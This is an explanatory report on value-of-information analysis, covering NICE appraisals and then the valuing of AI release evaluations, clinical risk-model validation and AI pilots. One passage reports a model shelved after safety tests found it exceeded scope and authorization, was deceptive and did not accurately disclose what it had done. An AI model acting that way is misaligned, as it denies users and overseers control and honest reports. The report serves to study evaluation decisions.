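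The eye-disease study in this pilot exposed a weakness. It looked at self-screening for people who had lost sight in one eye to macular degeneration and might lose it in the other. They could check the good eye at home with an Amsler grid, a printed pattern whose lines look distorted when the retina is damaged, and go for an examination and possibly treatment if they noticed a change. For patients who started with fairly good sight, self-screening had an 89% chance of being cost-effective, and the EVPI was £6.2 million.

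The researchers then changed the form of the model by assuming that all patients would seek help after a small loss of vision, whether or not they used the grid. Self-screening remained the best choice, but its chance of being cost-effective fell to 66%. The EVPI, which is the ceiling on the value of further research, rose about fivefold, from £6.2 million in the original model to £30.5 million. Doubt about the form of a model, rather than the numbers in it, is called structural uncertainty.

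Claxton and colleagues described two ways for NICE to use VOI analysis. Analysts could include it in every assessment, so that a committee would see the value of further evidence while deciding on the treatment. Alternatively, they could run it only on topics that a committee had already recommended for research. This would need fewer trained people at first, but NICE might miss valuable research that no committee had recommended.

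### "Only in research" and "approval with research"

"Only in research" means that the NHS pays for a treatment only within a study, while "approval with research" means that it pays for the treatment generally while research continues. By 2007, 43 of NICE's 455 guidance documents had included an "only in research" recommendation. Technology appraisals contained sixteen such recommendations, about 4% of their total.

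Nobody had to carry out the research. It went ahead only if a manufacturer or a public funder chose to pay, and critics suspected that NICE was using "only in research" as a polite way of saying no. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2012), in *Informing a decision framework*, set out when each kind of recommendation makes sense. Their framework has seven assessments:

1. Is the treatment expected to be cost-effective? The answer is only a starting point.
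2. Are there significant costs that the NHS could not recover? Besides equipment and training, these include the early losses from a treatment that costs a lot at the start and improves health only years later.
3. Does more research seem worthwhile? Like the EVPI, this depends on both the probability and the cost of a wrong decision.
4. Could researchers still do the study after approval? Approval may rule out a randomized trial, but a survey of patients' quality of life would usually still be possible.
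5. Will time resolve some of the uncertainty anyway, for example through a price cut or another trial's results?
6. Do the benefits of the research exceed its costs?
7. Do the benefits of immediate approval exceed its costs, including the value of any evidence that approval would prevent researchers from collecting?

The invented treatment from the previous section has an expected benefit of £500 per patient. If the two-year, £2 million trial can run after approval, it is worth more than it costs, so NICE should approve the treatment with research. If approval would make the trial impossible, NICE should approve the treatment and give up the trial, because patients would lose far more by waiting than the results are worth.

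Suppose instead that the expected benefit is only £50 per patient, with the same uncertainty. Patients lose £1 million in expected benefit by waiting two years, but the trial's results are worth about £7.7 million because the choice is close. After paying for the trial, the health system gains about £4.7 million by withholding general approval until the results arrive. "Only in research" is therefore the right recommendation, even though the treatment is expected to be cost-effective. Claxton and colleagues stress this case because the obvious approach would be to reserve "only in research" for treatments that look like poor value.

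The framework's designers expected a NICE committee to make the first five assessments routinely, mostly from analysis it already received. The main gap in that analysis concerned the fifth assessment, because forecasts of prices and new products were often proprietary or incomplete. The last two assessments required knowledge of trial design, research costs and competing priorities, in which NICE's committees had no particular expertise. The designers therefore proposed a separate Research Advisory Committee, to be consulted only when one of the two research options looked likely.

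It is harder to make sure that the research happens and is good enough to use. Once NICE had approved a treatment, it could not credibly threaten to withdraw it if the manufacturer failed to run a study. Even when the data arrive, they may not answer the question. In a British scheme for multiple sclerosis drugs, the NHS paid for treatment while researchers followed the patients, and the price was to change if the results were disappointing. The study had no control group, so it was difficult to tell how well the drugs worked.

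### What NICE asks for now

NICE's current appraisal manual (NICE, 2022; last updated 31 March 2026) contains much of what a VOI calculation needs, although its section on uncertainty does not mention VOI. Companies should normally base their estimates on probabilistic analysis. They should also explore different model structures and can give each a probability. They must report the chance that the treatment is cost-effective at £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, and the "error probability", which is the chance that it is not.

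EVPI depends on how much a wrong decision would lose, as well as on the probability of error. The invented treatment worth £500 per patient, with a standard deviation of £1,000, has an error probability of 31% and an EVPI of £198 per patient. A treatment worth £50 per patient, with a standard deviation of £100, has the same error probability, but its EVPI is £20 per patient.

NICE tells its committees to consider both the likelihood of a wrong decision and its consequences for patients and the NHS, and to expect stronger evidence when a treatment would have a large effect on NHS resources. Before asking for more research, committees should consider the potential value of the evidence, how long it would take to collect and whether their recommendation would make the study harder to do. They should then weigh the benefit to current patients against the benefit to future ones. This is close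 to the reasoning in the 2012 framework, but the committee decides by discussion and does not have to calculate an EVPI.

For medicines, NICE now has a funded form of approval with research, called managed access. A committee can choose it when a medicine could plausibly be cost-effective at its current price but the evidence is too uncertain. New data that could resolve the uncertainty must be expected from trials or obtainable from NHS patients, within five years and without undue burden. The NHS pays from two dedicated funds, the Cancer Drugs Fund and the Innovative Medicines Fund, each with £340 million a year. Devices and digital products have a separate route, which does not oblige the NHS to pay for them.

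Managed access deals with part of the enforcement problem. The company agrees to a temporary price and a plan for collecting data, and NICE appraises the medicine again at the end of the agreement. If the committee then turns it down, new patients cannot get it on the NHS. NICE does not have to withdraw a full approval, because the medicine never had one.

Before a medicine enters the scheme, NICE assesses whether data collection is feasible, whether it could resolve the main uncertainties and how much work it would create for patients and the health system. These checks can rule out a study that would not answer the question, but they do not establish whether the answer would be worth the cost of getting it, which the ENBS measures.

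### How often analysts do the calculations

VOI has remained uncommon in British assessments. A review of reports published between 2004 and 2013 found that only 25 of the 203 with economic models (12%) used VOI. A 2022 review connected with the Cancer Drugs Fund found little change. The Netherlands has gone further than England, and its national guideline for economic evaluations has asked for VOI since 2016.

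These counts measure how often analysts did the calculations, not how often anyone acted on them. A funder could have ignored some of the 25 analyses, or reached the same decision without them. A committee could also use the reasoning without the arithmetic, as NICE's manual encourages.

### Why uptake has stayed low

One common explanation is a shortage of time and skills. In both pilots the researchers accepted that few people could do the work, and they recommended training to NICE as a cost-effective solution. They were more worried about models that simulate patients one by one, which could be too slow for even an ordinary probabilistic analysis, and advised analysts to avoid them where a simpler structure would do. Regression methods developed since then have removed much of the extra computing that VOI needs. Computing time is therefore a weaker reason not to use VOI than it was in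 2005, although analysts still have to build a credible model.

Panel members and the programme's staff also worried about feeding poor trials into a precise-looking calculation. Claxton and colleagues replied that a panel relying on its own judgement has to deal with the same poor trials, without showing how much weight it gives them. With a model, analysts can leave out a doubtful study and see whether the answer changes. This is a good reason to build the model, but a weaker reason to trust the resulting EVPI, which may change a great deal when the assumptions change, as it did in the eye-disease study. Reporting a range shows this uncertainty, and may be enough if every figure in the range is well above the cost of a trial, or well below it.

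Another difficulty is that the calculation assumes doctors will follow the evidence. If half of them kept prescribing the old drug after a trial showed the new one was better, patients would receive much less than the calculated benefit. The researchers regarded changing medical practice as a separate task with its own costs, but they acknowledged that a funder must eventually choose between paying for another trial and paying to get existing results into use. They called for a method to compare the two.

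The division of responsibilities may be the hardest obstacle to remove. NICE can identify which uncertainty matters to its decision but can't commission the study, and the NIHR, which can, has to weigh it against proposals from the rest of medicine. A company has little reason to volunteer a large EVPI for its own drug, since the figure could be used to argue for delaying approval. Managed access brings the funding decision and the data collection together for some medicines. Ontario has tried something similar for other technologies, with a dedicated budget for studying treatments it funds conditionally, but that budget has often been too small to cover the full cost of a study.

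## What would the calculation look like for a decision to release an AI model?

An AI developer usually chooses which evaluations to run and then decides what to do with the model. England divides the corresponding health decisions between research funders and NICE. The developer is therefore close to the single decision-maker in Claxton's scheme, and each input to the health calculation has a counterpart in the release decision.

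| Input | Health system | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Keep the old treatment, adopt the new one, or pay for it only within research | Release the model, release it with restrictions, delay it or shelve it |
| Payoffs | QALYs gained minus costs, per patient | Benefits of the release minus the harm it causes, in total |
| Prior | Distribution of the new treatment's average net benefit | Probability that the model has a dangerous capability |
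| Study design | A trial of a stated size | An evaluation with a stated sensitivity and specificity |
| Affected population | Future patients with the condition | Users, and anyone the model could harm while it is available |
| Study cost | Trial budget, plus what patients lose while it runs | Staff, outside experts and computing, plus the cost of delay |

The affected population needs the most care, because the harm from a dangerous model may not grow with the number of users as a drug's benefit does. A single user could cause most of it. It is simpler to define the payoffs as the total harm and benefit of the release, so that they don't have to be multiplied by the number of people affected.

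Evaluations differ as much as trials do. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three common types. A relative capability assessment compares the new model's test scores with those of an older model that the developer has judged safe. A bottleneck assessment tests for one skill that experts think a novice would lack, such as the laboratory technique needed to make a biological weapon. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a safe version of the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without. Studies with human participants take longer than automated tests but can give stronger evidence.

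The calculation uses two numbers to describe each evaluation. Sensitivity is the chance that the evaluation flags a model that has the dangerous capability, and specificity is the chance that it clears a model that doesn't.

### An invented release decision

The figures in this example are invented. A developer has finished a model and thinks there is a 5% chance that it has a dangerous capability. If it does, releasing it without restrictions will cause $1bn of expected harm, averaged over cases with and without misuse. If it doesn't, the release will cause no such harm. The developer could instead restrict the model, for example by offering it only to vetted customers. This would prevent the harm but cost $40m in lost benefits, whether or not the model is dangerous.

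Putting real dollar values on these outcomes is harder, but a figure of around $1bn has precedent. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties on severe risks, counts among those risks a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1bn of losses in one incident.

Without a test, unrestricted release has an expected cost of 5% × $1bn, or $50m. Restriction costs $40m, so the developer should restrict the model. With perfect information, the developer would restrict the model only if it were dangerous, at an average cost of 5% × $40m, or $2m. The EVPI is therefore $40m − $2m, or $38m.

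That $38m comes entirely from the 95% chance that the model is safe, in which case the developer could avoid an unnecessary restriction costing $40m. Preventing harm adds nothing to the figure, because the developer would have restricted a dangerous model anyway.

### Two evaluations

The developer can choose between a basic evaluation, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, and a more rigorous one, with 0.95 and 0.90. The table shows the expected results of each evaluation on 10,000 models like this one, 500 of them dangerous and 9,500 safe. The dollar figures are averages per model.

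| | Basic | Rigorous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 450 | 475 |
| Dangerous models cleared | 50 | 25 |
| Safe models flagged | 1,900 | 950 |
| Safe models cleared | 7,600 | 8,550 |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 19% | 33% |
| Chance that a cleared model is dangerous | 0.65% | 0.29% |
| Cost of restricting flagged models | $9.4m | $5.7m |
| Harm from cleared models | $5.0m | $2.5m |
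| Total expected cost | $14.4m | $8.2m |
| EVSI | $25.6m | $31.8m |

After a clean result on the basic test, releasing the model has an expected cost of 0.65% × $1bn, or about $6.5m. This is well below the $40m cost of restricting it, so the developer should release it. After a flag, the expected cost of release is $191m, so the developer should restrict it. Following this rule costs $14.4m on average, compared with $40m for restricting every model. The difference of $25.6m is the EVSI.

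The rigorous test is worth $6.2m more than the basic one, because it saves $3.7m by raising fewer false alarms and $2.5m by missing fewer dangerous models. The developer should pay at most $6.2m for the extra rigour, and less if the longer test delays a release that would have brought benefits. If the basic test costs $2m and the rigorous one $7m, their ENBS is $23.6m and $24.8m respectively, so a delay costing more than $1.2m would make the basic test better. These values assume that the developer knows how accurate each test is, and a test that is less accurate than believed is worth less.

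The developer could also use both tests. The Frontier Model Forum describes a process in which a developer can start with a relative capability assessment and move on to more demanding ones if it can't establish that the model is safe, although the stages often overlap in practice. In the example, the developer could release any model that passes the basic test and run the rigorous test only on models that fail. If the two tests' errors are independent, this plan is worth $30.3m, nearly as much as running the rigorous test on every model. The developer would need the rigorous test less than a quarter of the time, so testing would cost $3.6m on average and the ENBS would be $26.6m, the highest of the three plans. The advantage would shrink if both tests tended to raise false alarms about the same safe models.

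### Ten times the harm

Now suppose a dangerous model would cause $10bn of expected harm, with everything else unchanged. Unrestricted release has an expected cost of $500m, so the developer still restricts the model if it has no test. Restriction still costs $40m, and perfect information would still reduce the expected cost to $2m, so the EVPI remains $38m.

The basic test, however, is now worthless, because the developer should restrict the model whatever the result. A model that passes still has a 0.65% chance of being dangerous, so releasing it would cost $65m on average.

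A model that passes the rigorous test has a 0.29% chance of being dangerous, so the expected cost of releasing it is $29m. This is less than the $40m cost of restricting it, so release is still justified. With the test, the average cost is $30.7m, made up of $5.7m for restricting flagged models and $25m for harm from dangerous models that pass. The EVSI is therefore $9.3m.

Repeating the calculation for other levels of harm gives the following values.

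| Expected harm if dangerous | Best choice without a test | EVPI | EVSI, basic | EVSI, rigorous | Value of extra rigour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | Release | $3.0m | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $400m | Release | $18.0m | $8.6m | $13.3m | $4.7m |
| $1bn | Restrict | $38.0m | $25.6m | $31.8m | $6.2m |
| $5bn | Restrict | $38.0m | $5.6m | $21.8m | $16.2m |
| $10bn | Restrict | $38.0m | $0 | $9.3m | $9.3m |
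| $20bn | Restrict | $38.0m | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Neither test is worth anything if releasing a dangerous model would cost $100m, because the developer would release even a flagged model, or if it would cost $20bn, because the developer would restrict even a cleared one. Between those figures, a test result can change the decision. As the cost increases, the value of extra rigour first rises, because missing a danger becomes more expensive, and then falls, as even the rigorous test becomes too weak to justify release.

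*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a paper about tests in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave, gives a rule for when to deploy. The developer should release the model only if the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than one to L. L is the loss ratio, the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from holding back a safe one.

In the example, the odds that the model is dangerous start at 1 to 19. A clean result on the basic test divides them by 8 (0.80/0.10), giving 1 to 152. A clean result on the rigorous test divides them by 18 (0.90/0.05), giving 1 to 342. When the harm is $1bn, wrongly releasing a dangerous model costs $960m more than restricting it, and wrongly restricting a safe one costs $40m, so L is 24 and a clean result on either test is enough to justify release. When the harm is $10bn, L is 249, and only a clean result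 on the rigorous test is enough.

Higher stakes therefore raise the standard of proof for release without making a given test more informative. The paper converts this standard into sample sizes. A regulator who starts with even odds and considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as a delay would need at least 915 samples if the harm rate in question is 1 in 100, and at least 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. The paper describes the smaller number as comfortably within reach of existing practice and the larger one as out of reach.

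A test that is worthless for one choice may still help with another. Suppose that in the $10bn case restrictions let through 2% of the harm from a dangerous model, or $200m, and that shelving the model would cost $70m but eliminate the risk. Without a test, the developer would restrict the model, at an expected cost of $50m. A flag from the basic test would raise the expected cost of restriction to $78m, so the developer would shelve the model instead. The basic test is now worth about $2m, because a flag would change the developer's decision.

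### A model that is probably safe

Suppose the developer thinks there is only a 1% chance that the model is dangerous, the harm is again $1bn, and restrictions would prevent all of it. Unrestricted release then has an expected cost of $10m. Without a test, the developer should release the model unrestricted. Perfect information would reduce the expected cost to $0.4m, so the EVPI is $9.6m.

A flag is now the result that could change the decision. Out of 10,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, the basic test would flag 90 dangerous models and about 1,980 safe ones, so a flagged model has only a 4.3% chance of being dangerous. That is just enough to justify restricting it, so the test is worth only $0.7m. The rigorous test raises half as many false alarms and is worth $5.2m.

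With the same 1% prior and $10bn of harm, the developer would restrict the model without a test. The EVPI is $39.6m, the basic test is worth $21.7m and the rigorous one $30.7m. The tenfold increase in harm made the basic test worthless when the prior was 5%, but here it makes the test about thirty times as valuable, because the model was less likely to be dangerous before testing and a clean result on the basic test is therefore enough to justify release.

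### When a result changes what the developer does

These values depend on the developer acting on the results. In the original $1bn example, if commercial pressure leads the developer to release half of the models that the basic test flags, the test's value falls from $25.6m to $7.8m. If the developer releases every flagged model, its expected cost is $50m, $10m more than if it had restricted the model without testing. Information can't make a decision worse on average if the decision-maker uses it well, but a developer that treats running a test as permission to release can end up worse off than if it hadn't tested.

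*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar principle to AI models used in engineering. An unreliable model poses no risk beyond its development costs if nobody uses its outputs. Before paying for an evaluation, a developer can check whether any result would change its choice by writing down what it would do after each one. Many developers already do part of this. The Frontier Model Forum explains that their safety frameworks specify in advance which capabilities would require safeguards.

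Test results sometimes change decisions. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI was scrapping the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, published by CNA, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model had improved in some respects but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". She also mentioned how it described its work to users. The Milwaukee Sun, under the same headline, adds the Wall Street Journal's finding that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done.

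The developer in this case was planning to release the model, so the tests were useful because they could reveal a problem, as in the 1% version of the example. The tests measured the model's behavior rather than whether it had a dangerous capability, but the calculation has the same form. The case shows that an evaluation can stop a planned release, but putting a dollar value on the evaluation would require estimates of the harm avoided, the benefits lost and the chance, before testing, that the model would fail.

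OpenAI's plan for its previous model, GPT-6 Astra, is an example of restricted release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company at first thought the model might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, at which a model can, for instance, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. After further evaluations, the company concluded that the model had reached that level. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested its safeguards. It then planned a general release in which only a group of testers could initially use the model for advanced cybersecurity work.

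The extra evaluations may not have changed that decision much. In its governance framework, OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule out that the model had. If it would have done the same with Astra, a result confirming the danger would not have changed its basic choice. Under such a policy, as in the 5% example, testing is valuable mostly because it can clear models that would otherwise be restricted unnecessarily. The results could still have helped OpenAI decide which safeguards to build and how long to wait.

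### Other people who use the results

An evaluation informs other decisions besides release, and regulators, customers, the public and other researchers may all learn from it. A calculation confined to the release decision can therefore undervalue the evaluation. Adding the other decisions to the calculation corrects this.

Suppose that in the original example we expect rival developers to have models with similar capabilities within a year. A government agency could spend $20m on defences that would prevent $300m of harm if such models are dangerous. For simplicity, assume the rival models will be dangerous if and only if this one is. At a 5% chance of danger, the defences would prevent only $15m of harm on average, so without more evidence the agency should not build them. A flag from the basic test would raise the chance to 19% and make the defences worthwhile.

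The EVSI of the basic test for the agency is $8.8m. The agency would build the defences after 23.5% of results. Averaged over all results, the defences would cost $4.7m and prevent $13.5m of harm. The rigorous test is worth $11.4m to the agency.

| Decision | Basic test | Rigorous test | EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release, with $1bn of harm | $25.6m | $31.8m | $38.0m |
| Public defences | $8.8m | $11.4m | $14.0m |
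| Both decisions | $34.4m | $43.2m | $52.0m |

The rigorous test is now worth more than the release decision's EVPI of $38m, which limits the test's value only for that decision. The extra rigour is now worth $8.8m, up from $6.2m. If the release would cause $10bn of harm, the basic test would still be worth nothing to the developer, but it would be worth $8.8m to the agency, provided the agency sees the result.

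The analyst can add the values because the two decisions are separate. If the agency's defences also reduced the harm from releasing this model, the analyst would need a single calculation covering both.

A regulator may decide on the same release as the developer. Tech Brew describes a report that the US government was "approving access customer by customer" while OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 model. If the regulator and the developer would make the same choice after every evaluation result, adding the evaluation's value to each of them would count the same benefit twice. The regulator's involvement matters when the two would choose differently, usually because they count different harms.

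Suppose the developer expects to bear only a tenth of the $1bn of harm, through lawsuits and lost business, but all of the $40m cost of restriction. The harm to the developer is then $100m, and by its own calculation it should release the model without testing. Society would lose $50m on average from that release, compared with $14.4m if the developer ran the basic test and acted on it. Jasper Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praises OpenAI's decision but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The arithmetic supports part of this argument, because a regulator that counted all the harm would require the test, which in this example is worth $25.6m to society but nothing to the company that would have to pay for it.

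Research on later models is harder to value, because nobody yet knows which decisions it will affect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a small number of staff access to a model trained for long tasks. The company found new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed, paused access and used what it had learned to build new evaluations. If a new evaluation is as accurate as the basic test and is used for five separate release decisions like the one in the example, it is worth five times $25.6m, or $128m, before the cost of running it. The value is multiplied by the number of future decisions, as it is by the number of patients in the health calculation, and both numbers are equally uncertain.

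When nobody can name a decision that a study would inform, Jackson and colleagues treat the choice of what estimate to report as the decision. They measure the study's value by how much it is expected to reduce the variance of that estimate. In the example, the basic test would reduce the variance by 13% and the rigorous test by 28%, regardless of the size of the harm. These percentages are useful for comparing two studies of the same question, but we can't use them to judge whether either study is worth its cost because they are not in dollars.

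A funder may still want to pay for such a study. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a framework for organisations choosing AI projects, considers a "shadow run", which can reveal an AI system's errors but not how much value the system would add. The run's EVSI for the question of value is therefore zero. The framework allows an organisation to fund the run anyway, to learn about risk or for another independent reason, if it states that reason.

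## Where have these methods been tried on algorithms and AI systems?

The most developed work on the value of testing an algorithm comes from medicine and concerns statistical models that predict a patient's risk. Researchers have also applied value-of-information calculations to AI systems, but mostly with invented or simulated data. A search of research preprints in late 2026 found no such calculation for an evaluation of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The search did not cover company documents or online forums, so one may exist.

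### Net benefit at a treatment threshold

A clinical risk prediction model uses facts about a patient, such as age and blood pressure, to estimate the probability of an event, such as death within 30 days. Before doctors use the model on a new population, researchers usually validate it by comparing its predictions with what happened to a sample of patients from that population. VOI can help them decide whether to run the validation study and how many patients to include.

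The calculation needs a single unit for the model's right and wrong answers. Doctors turn a predicted risk into a decision by choosing a threshold and treating everyone above it, and their choice of threshold implies an exchange rate. A doctor with a threshold of 2% is undecided about patients whose risk is exactly 2%. Out of 100 such patients, 2 will have the event and 98 will not, so the doctor must think that treating one patient who needs it is worth 49 unnecessary treatments. For a threshold z:

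Net benefit = share of true positives − share of false positives × z / (1 − z)

A true positive is a patient whom the model flags and who goes on to have the event, while a false positive is a flagged patient who does not. The exchange rate serves the same purpose as NICE's cost-effectiveness threshold, but the result is measured in true positives instead of pounds or QALYs.

Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Value-of-Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models*, applied the method to a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. They built the model from the records of 17,796 patients outside the United States, and asked whether American doctors should use it if they had data on only 500 American patients. The doctors could give more aggressive clot-dissolving treatment to nobody, to everybody, or only to patients whose predicted risk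 was above 2%.

A follow-up paper, *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2025), reports that 43 of the 500 patients died and that the model flagged 41 of them, along with 310 of the 457 survivors. Compared with treating everybody, using the model would miss 4 deaths per 1,000 patients but spare 294 survivors an unnecessary treatment. If avoiding 49 unnecessary treatments is worth one true positive, sparing those 294 survivors is worth 6, so the model's net benefit is higher by 2 true positives per 1,000 patients.

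The 95% interval for this advantage runs from about minus 5 to plus 5.5, so the advantage is not statistically significant. Sadatsafavi and colleagues, like Claxton, would still use the model because its average is higher.

To calculate the EVPI, they resampled the 500 patients 10,000 times, which gave 10,000 plausible versions of the truth. The model was the best option in 76% of them, and treating everybody was best in the other 24%. In one version, the model had a net benefit of 93.6 per 1,000 patients and treating everybody had 101.0, so a doctor who knew the truth would gain 7.4 by treating everybody instead. Averaged over all 10,000 versions, the gain is 0.5 true positives per 1,000 patients. About 800,000 Americans have a heart attack each year, so the EVPI is 400 true positives a year, equivalent to avoiding 19,600 unnecessary treatments.

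### What a validation study is worth

In the follow-up paper, a validation study of 1,000 more patients has an EVSI of 806 true positives a year, compared with an EVPI of 1,004. Increasing the sample beyond about 4,000 patients adds little. With the same model and data, if doctors used a threshold of 5% or 10% instead of 2%, the EVPI would be zero and no validation study would be worth running for this decision.

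The two papers put very different ceilings on the value of further research, 400 and 1,004 true positives, for what look like the same 500 patients. The prior explains most of the gap. The 2023 calculation relies on the patients' data alone, while the follow-up starts from a default flat prior, which treats every possible sensitivity as equally likely before the data are considered. Because the data include only 43 deaths, the flat prior lowers the model's expected sensitivity from 95% to 93%. That reduces the model's advantage over treating everybody from 2 true positives per 1,000 patients to about 0.2. The choice between the two is then almost even, which more than doubles the apparent value of further research.

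A gain of 806 true positives can't be compared with a research budget until it is converted into money. Sadatsafavi and colleagues prefer to postpone that conversion because it would require assumptions about patients' long-term health and costs. A funder can still make a rough judgment without it. Each of the 1,000 new patients adds about 0.8 true positives in the first year alone, so the study is worthwhile unless the funder thinks recruiting one patient costs more than 0.8 true positives are worth.

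In *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) give a version of the ENBS that makes this comparison, with the cost of recruiting patients also measured in true positives. They don't use this version in their example, which concerns a British model that predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will get worse. They imagine that London, which had in fact supplied data, is a new region where researchers are deciding how large a validation study to run.

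Under the conventional approach, researchers choose a sample large enough to estimate several measures of accuracy within set margins. Here that takes 1,056 patients, or 1,181 if they want to be 90% sure of meeting the margins. The calibration slope, which shows whether the predicted risks are too extreme or not extreme enough, determines both figures. The other measures need at most 522 patients. Going from 522 to 1,181 would increase the expected gain in net benefit by only 8.8%, so the paper recommends 522. The extra patients would make the slope estimate more precise but would seldom change whether doctors should use the model.

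The paper also considers a hospital that refuses to use any model without a local validation study, however good the model is expected to be. The baseline for the study's value should then be the hospital's current practice, not the best option on present evidence. This makes the study more valuable whenever the model already looks better than current practice. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer whose policy is to restrict every untested model.

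Researchers also often reduce the value of a study by judging a model only on the new sample and ignoring earlier evidence. The COVID-19 calculation assumes that they will do this, even though the earlier evidence on how many patients get worse was alone equivalent to a sample of 281. A decision-maker who discards good evidence in favour of a small new study can make worse decisions on average than with no study.

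These methods don't depend on how a model produces its predictions, and the COVID-19 paper explicitly includes models built with AI. *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson, 2022) advises caution with black-box machine learning, but it estimates the value of the data used to develop a model, which requires analysts to assume a form for the relationship between the patient's characteristics and the risk. A validation study needs only the model's correct and incorrect predictions on a representative sample of real cases with known outcomes. A hospital can collect such a sample, but a developer worried about a future attack can't.

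### NICE's early assessments of AI products

NICE assesses some AI products through early value assessment, a quick process that it introduced in 2022 for promising devices and digital products with little evidence behind them. An outside group, usually academics, has about nine weeks to review the evidence. A NICE committee can then approve the product for use while more research is done, recommend it only for use in research, or reject it.

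*Methods used in early value assessments for NICE* (Johnson, Orozco-Leal and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the 17 reports that outside groups had completed by July 2024. Two used VOI, both on digital therapies, one for adults with anxiety disorders and the other for children and young people with anxiety or low mood. The reports on two products that NICE labels as artificial intelligence did not use it. One product looks for signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays, and the other outlines organs and tumours for planning radiotherapy. The assessors lacked the data for a full economic evaluation of either product.

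NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2023) calls for more research on using the software alongside a clinician's own review. The committee had no value-of-information analysis, so it had no estimate of which missing evidence mattered most or whether collecting it was worth the cost. The guidance also mentions a £21 million government fund for AI diagnostics, which covers chest X-rays among other uses and supports evaluations in hospitals.

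Missing data don't rule out VOI in principle, because analysts can express their ignorance as a wide prior. But they also need a decision model and a probabilistic analysis of it, and only six of the 17 reports included that analysis. Lovell, Barnish and colleagues (2025), who carry out these assessments at the University of Exeter, explain in *NICE's early value assessment* that the deadline can force them to run the model with single values for the inputs. Asking experts for probability distributions in a structured way would help, but there is rarely time. Of the nine assessments that NICE published or updated in the year to September 2025, four built or adapted a full decision model.

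NICE's *Interim process and methods for early value assessment* asks for something close to a VOI analysis. Assessors should identify the uncertainties likely to drive the decision, and may consider what it would cost to withdraw a product later. An EVPPI analysis would rank those uncertainties by the value of resolving them.

The lack of a ranking matters because NICE asks for so much research. By May 2025, it had published 21 early assessments and recommended collecting more evidence in 19. Companies are responsible for collecting the data, usually within three years, and the only round of public funding so far supported seven projects. Lovell and colleagues fear a repeat of what happened with drugs, where many companies failed to collect the agreed data or collected data that did not settle the main question.

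### Deciding which AI pilots to fund

*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, by Vishal Srivastava of Johns Hopkins University, applies VOI directly to AI systems. An organisation first decides what a system may do during a pilot. It then decides whether the pilot is worth running by comparing its cost with the EVPI and the EVSI, and finally whether to expand. All the cases are synthetic, so the figures illustrate the method but don't estimate the value of any real pilot.

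Several of the cases concern customer refunds. An AI system can recommend refunds to staff, issue them after a person approves each one, or issue them by itself up to a limit.

| Proposed trial | Cost | EVPI | EVSI | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending refunds | $80,000 | $157,211 | $151,051 | Fund |
| Issuing refunds after approval | $140,000 | $341,766 | $335,104 | Redesign first |
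| Issuing refunds alone, live pilot | $200,000 | $88,629 | $86,105 | Do not fund |
| Issuing refunds alone, trial run | $15,000 | Not given | $0 | Run only to learn about risk |
| Knowledge assistant | $70,000 | $227,354 | $226,455 | Fund |

The simulated trial of the knowledge assistant shows how a good pilot can justify its cost by informing the decision to expand. The assistant works well and staff use it, but it loses about $162,000 a year, so the organisation does not expand it in its current form.

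The second row has the highest EVSI in the table, but no finding from the pilot could lead to approval at the proposed scale. The organisation's policy rates issuing refunds in 1,644 cases a day as a critical risk even if every required safeguard works, and forbids expansion at that level. The $335,104 figure assumes that good results would lead to expansion, so once the policy is included, the pilot's value for that decision is zero. An earlier version of Srivastava's software recommended funding the pilot. The pilot might still inform a decision about a smaller rollout, but the paper does not calculate its value for that purpose. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) applies the same principle to an agent already in use, whose evaluation has value only through the repairs it leads to.

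In the $15,000 shadow run mentioned earlier, the system would decide on real refund requests without carrying the decisions out. The run's EVSI is zero because it measures errors, not savings. However, a low error rate could lead the organisation to allow a live pilot with human approval, a benefit the paper leaves out. If the run had a one-in-ten chance of resulting in a pilot with a net value of $200,000, it would be worth $20,000, which is more than it costs.

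### Fifty-nine staged attempts

Srivastava also values a test of a safety control. Suppose 1% of the 1,644 daily cases are unsafe attempts, such as fraudulent claims, and each one the control misses costs $200. With no control, the organisation would lose about $1.2 million a year. Its policy allows losses of $300,000, so the control must stop 75% of unsafe attempts. Present evidence, about as strong as having seen the control stop 14 out of 20 attempts, suggests it stops 70%. Expansion would bring in $1.5 million before these losses, but the policy forbids it for now. The organisation could test the control further by staging 59 unsafe attempts. The paper gives an EVPI of $1,139,964 and an EVSI of $364,648 for this test.

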